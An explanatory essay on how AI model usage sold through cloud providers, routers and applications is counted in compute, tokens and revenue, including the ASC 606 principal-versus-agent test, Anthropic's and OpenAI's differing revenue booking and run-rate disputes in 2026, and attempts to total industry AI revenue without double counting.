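# Counting AI usage sold through clouds: who is credited with the compute, tokens and revenue

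## Who makes, hosts and sells a model, and the three things that are counted

Many people and businesses use AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini through a company other than the one that trained them. A bank can buy access to Claude from Anthropic, which trained it, or through a catalogue run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. It can also use Claude without knowing it, inside customer-service software. When the bank buys through AWS, both AWS and Anthropic may include the purchase in the figures they publish about their size, and anyone who adds the two figures then counts it twice. The purchase can also be missing from both figures. These errors matter to investors, and to regulators because some AI safety laws apply only to companies above a revenue threshold or models above a computing threshold.

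The company that trains a model is its developer. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. A host is a company whose data centres run the model for customers. An intermediary is any company between the developer and the final customer, whether a host, a reseller, a router that passes requests to one of several models, or the maker of an application. Companies often have more than one of these roles. For example, Google trains and hosts Gemini, and also hosts Claude, a competitor's model.

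### How a model reaches a customer

The arrangements differ in who holds the weights, who runs the model, who signs the contract, who sends the bill and who can read users' prompts and the model's answers.

| Route | Holds the weights | Runs the model | Contracts with the customer | Sends the bill | Can read the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | Developer | Developer, often on rented machines | Developer | Developer | Developer |
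| Cloud's own service (OpenAI models on Azure) | Developer and cloud | Cloud | Cloud | Cloud | Cloud |
| Developer sells through a cloud, cloud runs the model (Claude on Amazon Bedrock) | Developer and cloud | Cloud | Developer | Cloud | Cloud |
| Developer sells through a cloud, developer runs the model (Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Microsoft Foundry) | Developer | Developer, sometimes on the cloud's machines | Developer | Cloud | Developer |
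| Router | Developer or host behind the router | Developer or host behind the router | Router | Router | Router, and whoever runs the model |
| Application | Developer or host behind the application | Developer or host behind the application | Application maker | Application maker | Application maker, and whoever runs the model |
| Open weights, run by the user | Anyone with a copy | The user | Nobody, beyond a licence | Nobody, or the owner of rented machines | The user |

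In a direct sale, the customer's software sends text to the developer's programming interface (API), and the developer charges by the amount of text processed. *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs*, a FinOps Foundation guide for managers of company technology spending, says that programmers often open API accounts with a credit card before the purchasing department knows about them. The sale is still direct if the developer runs its model on someone else's machines. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS* refers to the company's "primary cloud", which suggests that Anthropic rents machines. A cloud that rents out chips this way earns money from AI without selling use of a model.

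A cloud can also license a model and sell it as its own service, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models on its cloud, Azure. Microsoft states that it hosts these models in its own environment, that they do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, and that OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts or the models' answers. Any figure OpenAI has for this usage therefore presumably comes from Microsoft.

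On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's catalogue of models, the seller varies by model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, which sets out the contract terms, identifies Anthropic as the seller of Claude and AWS as the seller of Qwen, a family of models that Alibaba trained. AWS's *Use product ID condition keys to control access* lists DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI among the developers whose Bedrock models do not go through AWS Marketplace, the company's shop for other firms' software, but this does not establish who sells each model.

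A bank that uses Claude on Bedrock accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and pays AWS, which runs the model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each model developer's software into accounts that its Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer has no access to those accounts, so it cannot see the logs or prompts. AWS receives a fee for the infrastructure and a share of the sale, according to *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Which company books the bank's full payment as revenue depends on an accounting test of who controls the service before the customer receives it (the principal) and who only arranges the sale (the agent).

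Developers, clouds and customers each have a reason to accept the arrangement. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that the developer gains access to the cloud's customers and to computing capacity without signing an expensive multi-year contract. The cloud takes on more risk than it would by renting out chips at a fixed price, but they estimate that it earns better margins. Customers like it because many large companies have already committed to spending a set amount with a cloud. When OpenAI brought its models to Amazon's Bedrock, it announced that eligible customers could count their use of Codex, its coding tool, towards such a commitment (OpenAI, 2026). Codex used this way is an OpenAI product running on an OpenAI model, but Amazon processes all the data.

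Claude Platform on AWS works differently from Claude on Bedrock, despite the similar name. Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts, while AWS handles login and billing. AWS describes the same division, and adds that the price matches Anthropic's own and that the data leaves AWS for a location Anthropic chooses. A company that already buys directly from Anthropic and then signs up through AWS receives a second, separate Anthropic account, so a count of customers can include it twice.

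According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates the Claude service in Microsoft Foundry, Azure's model catalogue, and for some models the customer can choose whether it runs on Azure's machines or on Anthropic's infrastructure. If the customer chooses Azure, prompts and answers stay there, but Anthropic keeps the usage and billing data on its own systems and so can count this usage itself. Azure bills the customer in "Claude Consumption Units" rather than tokens. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported from Microsoft's documentation that Anthropic remains both seller and operator. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* confirms that customers receive a single invoice and adds that eligible customers can count the cost toward an Azure commitment. Azure thus sells OpenAI's models as its own service but bills for Claude on Anthropic's behalf, so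 an Azure invoice doesn't reliably show who runs the model.

The company that can read a model's traffic is not always the one that wants it reviewed. For Claude Fable 5 and its successors, Anthropic makes human review a condition of access on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them. Amazon (2026) describes two OpenAI models on Bedrock as designed so that no one can access customers' prompts or outputs.

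A router such as OpenRouter offers many models through one interface and charges the customer in prepaid credits or on a single invoice. The FinOps Foundation warns that this can hide which developers and models caused the cost. Some companies instead run router software on their own machines. That software directs the traffic, but whoever sells the model still sends the bill, so a router may or may not be an additional seller.

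The same ambiguity affects applications. The maker of an accounting package or a coding assistant typically charges per user, chooses the model and pays for it out of that fee. Some coding assistants also let customers connect their own accounts with a model developer, which then bills them directly for the model. Anthropic's commercial terms allow customers to build products on Claude for their own users but forbid them to resell the service itself without approval.

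Finally, some developers publish their models' weights, which a company can download and run on its own computers or on rented ones. Microsoft, for example, lets customers place a model's weights on dedicated virtual machines that the customers manage. The customer pays for machines and staff, with no charge per token, and the developer may never learn that the usage took place. Danilo Poccia, on the AWS News Blog, describes a paid version in a section of Bedrock, where the customer pays a software fee (which may be zero) to the developer and a separate hosting fee that depends on the machines.

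### Compute, tokens and revenue

Compute is the amount of calculation that chips perform. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total used to create a model, and it depends on which steps are counted. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and it uses compute for as long as anyone uses the model. Companies also describe compute by the number of their chips or the electrical power of their data centres, but these figures measure capacity, much of which can sit idle.

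A token is a small unit of text, code or image data, often a short word or part of a longer one. Sellers usually meter and bill a model's input and output in tokens. With each new message in a conversation, the software sends the model the whole history again, along with the maker's standing instructions and any documents it has looked up. All of this counts as input, so token counts can grow much faster than the number of questions users ask.

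Revenue is what a company earns from its customers over a period. Many of the revenue figures that AI companies announce are run-rate revenue, a measure that scales recent sales up to a year and that accounting standards do not define.

These three measures do not move together, so an outsider cannot work out one from another. The most obvious reason is that token prices vary. According to the FinOps Foundation's guide, a token from a developer's best model costs 50 to 100 times as much as one from its smallest, and an output token costs three to five times as much as an input token. Work that can wait is about half price. A company could double its tokens and still lose revenue because its customers moved to a smaller model. It can also earn revenue from customers who use few or no tokens, since some pay for reserved capacity they don't use and others pay per user for an application they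 seldom open.

A person who chats with a model on a free plan uses tokens and compute but adds nothing to revenue. When modeling Anthropic's computing costs, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues therefore separate inference for free users, inference for paying users, and training and research. Training earns nothing while it is under way, and if the developer then withholds the model, the large amount of compute used to train it produces no sales.

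A developer also uses its own model, for example to write software, run experiments or help build the next model. This takes compute and produces tokens, but no customer pays for it, so a measure based on revenue misses it. The gap matters for safety because a developer can use its most capable model internally before selling it to anyone.

Even a single company can record these measures in different places. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports sales of access to Gemini under Google Cloud, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that it puts the cost of training Gemini in a separate, group-wide category. Google Cloud's accounts are therefore an incomplete record of Google's AI activity.

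### Totals and responsibilities

People count AI usage for two purposes, and a count that is wrong for one can be correct for the other. Someone who wants a total, such as all the tokens that models processed last month, has to credit each unit to only one company. If a customer sends a request through a router to Claude on Bedrock, the router and AWS each record the tokens, and Anthropic may include them in its own figure, although the model processed them only once. Whether the credit goes to the developer, the host or the last seller affects each company's share but not the total, provided the same choice applies to every company.

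A rule about responsibility determines who must do something, and it can properly assign the same unit of usage to two companies. The developer knows how it trained the model and can test it before release. On Bedrock, AWS can read the traffic and Anthropic cannot, so AWS is better placed to notice a customer who misuses the model. Giving each company a duty over the same request would not be double counting. If lawmakers made only one of them responsible, they could leave a duty with a company that cannot carry it out.

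Legal thresholds fall somewhere between the two purposes. To decide which duties apply, state laws in California, New York and Illinois use a company's revenue, and the EU's AI Act uses a model's training compute. Each threshold needs a clear rule about what to count. But two companies can include the same dollar and both pass a revenue threshold without making any total wrong, because nobody adds their revenues together. Whether lawmakers meant to cover both companies is a question about the law's purpose, not arithmetic.

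Undercounting is the opposite error, in which a unit that belongs in a total appears in nobody's figure. A developer may leave out usage on a cloud because it cannot see that usage, while the cloud leaves it out because it regards the model as the developer's product. Applications can charge a monthly fee that doesn't show how many tokens were used. Open-weight models run on private machines may leave no public record, and a developer's internal use generates no invoice that an outsider could find. Undercounting is harder to notice than double counting, where there are at least two published figures to compare. Both errors can also occur in the same total and partly cancel out, so the total may look plausible even though it contains both.

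## How Anthropic and OpenAI count sales made through clouds

A customer who buys $100 of Claude through a cloud pays the cloud, which keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and counts the cloud's fee as an expense. When a customer spends $100 on an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure, OpenAI reportedly records only about $20, the share it receives from Microsoft. Both companies comply with US accounting rules, according to the Axios article *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). In October 2026 the published figure for OpenAI's annualised sales dropped by about $20 billion, and one explanation offered was the choice of accounting method.

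Much more is public about Anthropic than about OpenAI. Anthropic filed a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, on October 26, 2026. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI is a private company, though The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) reports that a listing is widely expected in 2027. For now, outsiders know how OpenAI counts cloud sales mainly from journalists and analysts.

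### The test in ASC 606

US companies record sales under Topic 606 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 606). When more than one company takes part in a sale, each must decide whether it is the principal, which records the full price, or an agent, which records only its fee or commission.

The company first identifies the service the customer is buying. This is harder for an AI model than for shoes sold through a website. A bank that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock might be buying the model's answers, or a bundle in which Amazon's security controls and login system matter as much as the model. If the service is the answers alone, Anthropic has a better claim to be the provider.

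Next, the company asks whether it controls that service before the customer receives it. Control means being able to direct how the service is used and to obtain substantially all of the remaining benefit from it. A company can't hold a model's answer in stock, because the answer doesn't exist until the model generates it. Under ASC 606, however, a company can control a right to a service that someone else performs, provided it can direct the other party to perform the service on its behalf. For example, a builder who hires a roofer can still be the principal for the roof. Anthropic can therefore be the principal on Bedrock even though AWS runs the model, but only if AWS is in effect working as Anthropic's subcontractor.

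Where control is unclear, ASC 606 provides three indicators:

- **Responsibility for delivery.** The principal is usually the company that has promised the service to the customer and has to put it right if it fails.
- **Inventory risk.** The principal often commits to buying the goods or capacity before it has a customer, and loses money if nobody comes.
- **Power over price.** The principal usually sets what the customer pays, although some agents have a say in this too.

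The indicators are evidence of control, which is the test. They have no fixed weights, and a company can't decide the question by counting how many support its position. Sending the bill is not one of the indicators, so AWS doesn't become the principal by invoicing the bank.

The test leaves room for judgement. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and on the case they make to the SEC. The cloud and the developer also apply the test separately to the same sale, and their answers may be inconsistent. Adding the clouds' AI revenue to the developers' could therefore give the wrong total.

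A developer can also report a small revenue figure without being an agent. If it licenses a model to a cloud and the cloud sells its own service built on that model, the developer's customer is the cloud. The developer then records the royalty the cloud pays, not the price the cloud charges its customers.

### The same $100 under each method

The table applies the methods to a customer who spends $100. For Claude, it uses a $16 fee from an analysis of Anthropic's 2025 figures in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). For OpenAI, it uses the share of about 20 cents per dollar given in Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

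| Sale | Developer's revenue | Partner's share | Where the partner's share goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through a cloud, as Anthropic books it | $100 | About $16 | Anthropic's expenses |
| Claude through a cloud, if Anthropic booked it net | About $84 | About $16 | Outside Anthropic's accounts |
| OpenAI model through Azure, as OpenAI reportedly books it | About $20 | About $80 | Outside OpenAI's accounts |
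| OpenAI model through Azure, if OpenAI booked it gross | $100 | About $80 | OpenAI's expenses |
| OpenAI model bought directly from OpenAI | $100 | The revenue share OpenAI owes Microsoft | OpenAI's expenses |

The method doesn't affect profit. If Anthropic booked the Claude sale net, its revenue and expenses would both fall by $16. But its profit margin would be higher, because the same profit would be divided by less revenue.

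Even if both companies reported net revenue, their figures would not be comparable, because the cloud partner's share covers different things in each case. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure, so OpenAI presumably pays little or nothing out of its $20 to run them. Anthropic's $84 may have to cover more, because it isn't clear whether the $16 includes AWS's infrastructure fee on Bedrock as well as its share of the sale. Part of the gap between $84 and $20 may therefore reflect who pays for the hardware, and an investor comparing the two figures could easily overestimate how much better Anthropic's deal is.

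The last row of the table looks odd beside OpenAI's treatment of Azure. Microsoft takes a share of both OpenAI's sales to its own customers and sales through Azure, but OpenAI reportedly deducts that share from revenue only for the Azure sales.

### The case for each company's method

The contracts are Anthropic's best argument that the clouds act as its agents. Even on Bedrock, Anthropic is the contractual seller of Claude. Its case is stronger on Claude Platform on AWS and in Microsoft Foundry, where it also operates the service. There, the cloud does little more than handle the customer's account and collect the money, as agents commonly do.

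Anthropic can also point to inventory risk, because it would still have to pay for computing capacity if demand for Claude fell. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that the company has promised to spend large sums on capacity with those three providers whether or not it uses it.

Anthropic's case is weakest for Claude on Bedrock. AWS runs the model, and a bank whose service failed would presumably call AWS first. AWS also takes on more risk than it would by renting out chips, so it bears at least some of the inventory risk. Anthropic would have to show that AWS runs the model on Anthropic's behalf. The contract terms support that reading but don't settle it, and a reasonable accountant could probably argue either side.

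One figure from the prospectus shows that Anthropic applies its view consistently. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* quotes the company as saying that no single customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Three clouds handled 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year, so if Anthropic counted the clouds as customers, at least one would have accounted for well over 10%, unless cloud sales collapsed in the third quarter. Anthropic must therefore be treating the companies that use Claude as its customers, as a principal would.

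Futurum Group reports that OpenAI treats Microsoft as the primary provider of sales made through Azure. OpenAI's argument is that Microsoft sells and runs the service. OpenAI cannot observe the service and has no part in running it, so it would be hard to claim that OpenAI controls it. On these facts OpenAI looks like a licensor collecting a royalty, and $20 is a fair measure of what it sold to Microsoft.

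The same reasoning supports the way OpenAI books its direct sales. When a customer buys from OpenAI, OpenAI makes the promise, supplies the service and sets the price. OpenAI owes Microsoft, as a business partner, a share of its own income, much as a restaurant might owe its landlord a percentage of takings but still record the full price of each meal.

Both companies may be counting revenue correctly under their own contracts. But Anthropic's method is more useful for comparing how much customers spend on each company's models, because its revenue includes everything that customers paid through clouds. OpenAI's figure leaves out about four-fifths of what customers spend on its models through Azure.

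OpenAI now also sells through Amazon Bedrock, and it does not appear to have explained publicly how it books those sales. They resemble its Azure sales in that the cloud company processes the data. But the coding tool Codex is OpenAI's own product, and if OpenAI is also the seller under the contract, its position is close to Anthropic's. How OpenAI books Bedrock sales could affect its reported growth. If it booked them in full and Azure sales at a fifth, and a customer moved $100 of spending from Azure to Bedrock, OpenAI's revenue on that spending would rise from $20 to $100 even though the customer used the models no more than before.

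### How Anthropic calculates its run rate

Most of the public argument has been about run-rate revenue. Anthropic calculates it by multiplying its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adding its monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. National Law Review gives this definition from the prospectus. It matches one that Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews had reported in May from an unnamed source, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

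Suppose customers paid $4 billion in usage fees over 28 days and $1 billion in monthly subscriptions. Thirteen 28-day windows make 364 days, so the run rate would be $52 billion (13 × $4 billion) plus $12 billion (12 × $1 billion), or $64 billion. A 28-day window always contains four of each weekday, so an extra or missing weekend doesn't distort the result.

The formula is very sensitive to recent usage. An extra $100 million in the 28-day window raises the run rate by $1.3 billion, even if it came from a single project that has since finished. Usage fees also make up most of Anthropic's revenue. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile from a research firm that covers private companies, puts them at $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $6.9 billion from subscriptions.

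When a company is growing this fast, its run rate is far above its revenue over the past year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Its revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion, based on the quarterly and annual figures that Sacra takes from the prospectus. The run rate is what Anthropic would earn in a year if customers kept spending at October's pace. They might spend more, or they might spend less if prices fall. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

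The quarterly accounts offer a rough check on the run rate. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. That falls between the run rates Sacra gives for July ($65 billion) and October ($80 billion), as it should if sales rose through the period. So the run rate seems to describe recent sales fairly, though this doesn't show whether it is a good forecast.

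Annualising does not remove the difference between gross and net revenue. Anthropic's revenue includes the clouds' fees, so its run rate does too, and multiplying by 13 scales up the fees with everything else. Axios, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI annualises recent sales in roughly the same way, so most of the disagreement is about which sales to include.

### The dispute from April to October 2026

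In April 2026, OpenAI claimed that the way Anthropic counted cloud sales added about $8 billion to Anthropic's run rate. OpenAI is a competitor and has an obvious interest in Anthropic appearing smaller, and Anthropic had not then published accounts that outsiders could use to check the claim.

By September, the run rates under discussion were more than $65 billion for Anthropic and more than $40 billion for OpenAI. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net reporting would reduce Anthropic's figure by only 6–10%. On that estimate, Anthropic would still be $19 billion to $21 billion ahead, and the difference in accounting would explain at most about a quarter of the gap. The source was anonymous, and Axios did not publish the calculation behind the range.

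Later that month Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached nearly $70 billion. On October 8 Mills corrected this to about $50 billion. Citing unnamed sources, she said the higher figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by adding back the part of partner sales that OpenAI normally leaves out, because investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

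The arithmetic of this explanation is plausible, though it implies a large business on Azure. At a 20% share, every dollar that OpenAI books from Azure represents five dollars of customer spending, so grossing up adds four dollars. To add $20 billion, OpenAI would need about $5 billion of annualised revenue from Azure, with customers there spending about $25 billion a year on its models, a little over a third of its grossed-up total. That proportion is plausible, since Anthropic makes nearly half of its sales through clouds, but OpenAI has not published a figure to confirm it.

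Another published explanation is that the $70 billion came from applying a 70% growth rate to the earlier figure of $40 billion. That gives $68 billion, which fits "nearly $70 billion" well. But OpenAI's run rate rose by no more than 25% between August and October, from just over $40 billion to about $50 billion, so the 70% would have to describe a longer period or only part of the business. If this explanation is correct, the $70 billion was a mistake and is not evidence about OpenAI's sales through Azure.

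Mills's account is somewhat better supported, because Axios was correcting a figure it had published itself. But it still depends on unnamed sources, and so does any use of the $70 billion as a measure of what customers spend on OpenAI's models.

If the gross-up is right, Axios's September comparison understated how much accounting matters. It converted Anthropic to net reporting, which removes about 16 cents from each dollar sold through a cloud, whereas converting OpenAI to gross reporting adds about 80 cents to each dollar sold through Azure. With Sacra's $80 billion estimate for Anthropic and the October figures for OpenAI, Anthropic leads by about $30 billion as the companies report revenue and by about $10 billion if both report gross. The Anthropic estimate is for the end of October and OpenAI's figure was published on October 8, so the comparison probably favors Anthropic a little.

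### Testing the 6–10% claim against the prospectus

Anthropic's filings allowed a check on the size of the clouds' fees. Its 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, and Reuters found that $2.16 billion of that, or 47%, came through clouds. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid about $351 million in distribution fees. That is 16% of the cloud sales and just under 8% of all revenue, well within the range the source gave Axios.

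In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion, and Hindustan Times reports that clouds accounted for 48% of it, or about $7.8 billion. Fees to "channel partners", the companies that help Anthropic sell, rose by $2.7 billion compared with the first half of 2025, and that increase alone equals about 17% of revenue for the first half of 2026.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
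| Revenue | $4.59 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Sold through clouds | $2.16 billion (47%) | About $7.8 billion (48%) |
| Partner fees | About $351 million | At least $2.7 billion |
| Fees as a share of all revenue | About 8% | About 17% |
| Fees as a share of cloud sales | About 16% | About 35%, if clouds received all of them |

Partner fees in the first half of 2026 can't have been much more than the rise, because Anthropic's entire expense line for "sales, marketing, and partnerships", which includes them, was only $120 million in the first half of 2025. The fees were therefore between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion. The Hindustan Times article gives $3.2 billion for the entire expense line in the first half of 2026, which also covers advertising and other selling costs, although its subheading gives that figure for the fees alone.

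Fees doubled as a share of revenue, although the clouds' share of sales hardly changed. One possible explanation is that the clouds took a larger cut. Anthropic signed a deal with Microsoft in November 2025, so the 2026 figures include a third large cloud, whose terms may differ from those of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google may also have changed.

The fees may also include payments to companies that aren't clouds. Hindustan Times describes channel partners as a group that "includes" the cloud providers, which implies there are others. Sacra reports that Anthropic also sells through software companies such as Snowflake and works with consulting firms such as Deloitte and PwC, and some of these may earn commissions or referral fees. Part of the fees could also be for infrastructure, if Anthropic counts what AWS charges for running Claude on Bedrock as a partnership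 expense rather than a computing cost.

If the clouds had kept the same 16 cents per dollar as in 2025, they would have received about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That is just under 8% of Anthropic's revenue, so the 6–10% claim would still hold. But it would leave about $1.4 billion in fees unexplained, more than the three largest clouds would have received. Consulting firms and software resellers seem unlikely to have earned that much from the other half of Anthropic's sales. It seems more likely that the clouds took a higher cut, which would explain at least part of the rise. In that case the source's range was too low by September, or it relied on figures from 2025.

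If switching to net reporting had cut Anthropic's $65 billion run rate by 17%, the rate would have fallen by about $11 billion, to $54 billion. Anthropic would still have led OpenAI's $40 billion by about $14 billion, a smaller lead than the $19 billion to $21 billion that Axios calculated.

OpenAI's April claim of about $8 billion also looks better than it would have on the 2025 figures, though still a little high. Sacra gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.56 billion in the second, or about $19 billion and $46 billion a year. The April run rate was presumably somewhere between these. Seventeen per cent of that range is $3 billion to $8 billion, so OpenAI's figure is right only at the very top. At the 2025 fee level, the effect would have been less than $4 billion.

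Rising partner fees also make Anthropic's reported revenue grow faster than the revenue it keeps. Reported revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while revenue after partner fees was 12 or 13 times as high. The difference is small compared with that growth, but it would matter more in a slower year, because a company that reports gross revenue can show an increase while its partners keep a growing share.

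### The SEC's review

Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, 2026, and amended it five times before publishing. Futurum Group had predicted that the choice between principal and agent would be a focus of the SEC's review. According to National Law Review, SEC staff can ask a company to clarify its accounting policies during a review, and companies often respond by revising their filings.

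The review does not appear to have changed Anthropic's method. Reuters reported 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion from a confidential copy it saw in September, and the public version gives $4.59 billion. If Anthropic had switched to net reporting for its cloud sales, the figure would have dropped to about $4.2 billion. The November 2 amendment added third-quarter results and brought revenue for the first nine months to $33.24 billion, which is the earlier half-year figure plus the new quarter.

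This is weaker than an endorsement, because the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not passed judgement on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy. SEC staff may have questioned the treatment of Bedrock and accepted Anthropic's answer, or they may have focused on something else. Axios expects the letters between the SEC and Anthropic to include the company's justification for its accounting. Anthropic listed on November 19, and the SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a review ends before releasing such letters, so mid-December is the earliest they are likely to appear.

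## Adding up the industry's revenue without counting a dollar twice

Suppose a customer pays $100 to the maker of a coding assistant. The maker pays $60 to the developer of the model inside it, the developer pays a cloud $30 to run the model, and the cloud pays a chipmaker $15. Each company correctly records what its own customer paid. Together they report $205 of revenue, although the original customer spent only $100.

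| Company | Revenue | Paid to the next company | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application maker | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Developer | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud | $30 | $15 | $15 |
| Chipmaker | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| Total | $205 | $105 | $100 |

Value added is a company's revenue minus what it buys from other companies. Statisticians add up value added to calculate GDP because adding up revenue would count a baker's flour twice, once when the mill sells it and again in the price of the bread. In this example, value added totals $100, the same as final spending. Subtracting the $105 of sales between companies from the $205 of total revenue gives the same answer.

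The $205 total depends partly on how many companies share the work. A single company that did everything in the table would report $100. A merger can therefore shrink the simple sum of revenues even if customers buy the same things.

Subtracting sales between companies also corrects for the difference between gross and net booking. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through a cloud, Anthropic might record $100 and the cloud a $16 fee, for a total of $116. If the customer spends $100 on an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft might record $100 and OpenAI a $20 royalty, for a total of $120. Subtracting the payment between the two companies leaves $100 in both cases. This is difficult in practice because companies seldom publish what they pay each other.

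Chips need separate treatment because clouds use them for years after buying them. In the first quarter of 2026, customers spent about $30 billion on generative AI, while Nvidia alone took in $81.6 billion for chips, according to the economist Brad DeLong in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. Most of those chips will serve later customers. Adding chip sales to customer spending counts each chip once when the cloud buys it and again, gradually, in the prices the cloud charges.

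### Exponential View's $175 billion

The best-known attempt to remove these overlaps comes from Exponential View, a research newsletter founded by Azeem Azhar. It estimates that generative AI revenue was running at about $175 billion a year in June 2026. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, cites this estimate.

Azhar describes his team's method in a podcast interview, Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*. They estimated the revenue of about a thousand companies, then modelled the finances of the main developers and of the AI businesses inside Microsoft, Google and Amazon to work out how much each passes on to its suppliers. They checked the results against chip purchases, data-centre power and leaked figures. The total for the twelve months to June was $110 billion, excluding China and chip sales.

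*The Shape of The AI Economy*, The Business Engineer's summary of Exponential View's report, illustrates the deduction with almost the same chain as the table. Its chain stops at the cloud, so the deduction reduces $190 of reported revenue to $100.

Azhar's total includes the money developers spend on renting computers for training. In the table, a developer's payment to a cloud is not counted because the customer's $100 already covers it. But developers also pay for training with money from investors. If the developer in the table raised $20 from investors and spent it on training, customers would still have spent $100, but a total that included the training would be $120. Including it is defensible, since statisticians also treat spending on a lasting asset as final spending. However, it makes the $175 billion more than customers pay for AI, by an amount Azhar did not give.

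Training probably helps explain why the clouds' share is so large. The Business Engineer attributes 82% of the deduplicated revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to the companies that host models, 11% to developers and 7% to applications. DeLong, reading the same research, puts hosts at $22.5 billion of the $30 billion, or 75%, and developers at 17%. He counts Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the developers, which may account for some of the difference. In both estimates, hosts receive far more than the $30 in every $100 that the example suggests.

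Azhar acknowledges that no auditor has checked the work. His team estimated most of the payments between companies, and if an estimate is too low, the total still counts some money twice. I would treat $175 billion as a reasonable indication of scale, but I'm not very confident in the second digit.

### From $1.478 trillion to $37 billion

Published totals for 2025 differ by a factor of 40. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) tries to connect the largest total, from the market research firm Gartner, to the smallest, from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. It is a single-author working paper that relies entirely on public documents.

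| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $1.478 trillion | Gartner | All AI spending, including phones, PCs, chips and servers |
| $307 billion | IDC, another research firm | AI software, services and related hardware for businesses |
| About $123 billion | Dubach's sum of sellers' revenue | Disclosed or estimated AI revenue, after deductions for overlap |
| $63.2–72.5 billion | Dubach's "audit-grade" floor | Only revenue in company accounts or stated on earnings calls |
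| $37 billion | Menlo Ventures | US businesses' spending on generative AI |

The first step, from Gartner's figure to IDC's, accounts for about four-fifths of the fall, and it is mostly due to the firms counting different things. Gartner includes $298 billion of smartphones with AI features and only $14 billion of generative AI models, while IDC leaves out consumer devices. But removing all the phones, PCs, servers and chips from Gartner's list still leaves $613 billion, twice IDC's figure, so the two firms must also define AI software and services very differently.

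Dubach next switches from what buyers spend to what sellers report, and removes the double counting. Sellers' figures add up to $385.7 billion a year. He subtracts $254.4 billion of chip sales and $18 billion of models sold through clouds ($11 billion for OpenAI's models and $7 billion for Anthropic's), which leaves $113.3 billion. He then adds about $9 billion for server makers such as Dell and for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. That $9 billion excludes the Nvidia chips inside the servers and CoreWeave's sales to Microsoft, and it brings the total to about $123 billion.

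The last two steps remove real sales. Dubach reaches the floor by dropping figures whose sources he considers too weak, including the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. Menlo's figure comes from a survey of 495 decision-makers at US businesses, so it excludes consumers and the rest of the world.

Dubach's deductions miss two kinds of payment in the chain in the first table. Chip sales and the $18 billion explain the whole drop from $385.7 billion to $113.3 billion, so the deductions cannot include what application makers pay developers. When the coding company Cursor pays Anthropic for Claude, for example, the money stays in both companies' figures. Dubach also does not subtract what developers pay to rent computing capacity from clouds, which is probably a larger amount.

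The deduction for OpenAI's models, though, looks too big. Dubach removes the full $11 billion that Microsoft earns from selling them, reasoning that OpenAI also counts it as revenue. But OpenAI reportedly records only about a fifth of its models' sales through Azure, so the overlap would be closer to $2 billion. Dubach applies the same accounting assumption to every company and acknowledges that the question is unsettled.

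The floor, by contrast, counts too little. It leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's own revenue, yet Dubach still subtracts sales of their models from the clouds' figures, so those sales, worth up to $18 billion, aren't counted at all.

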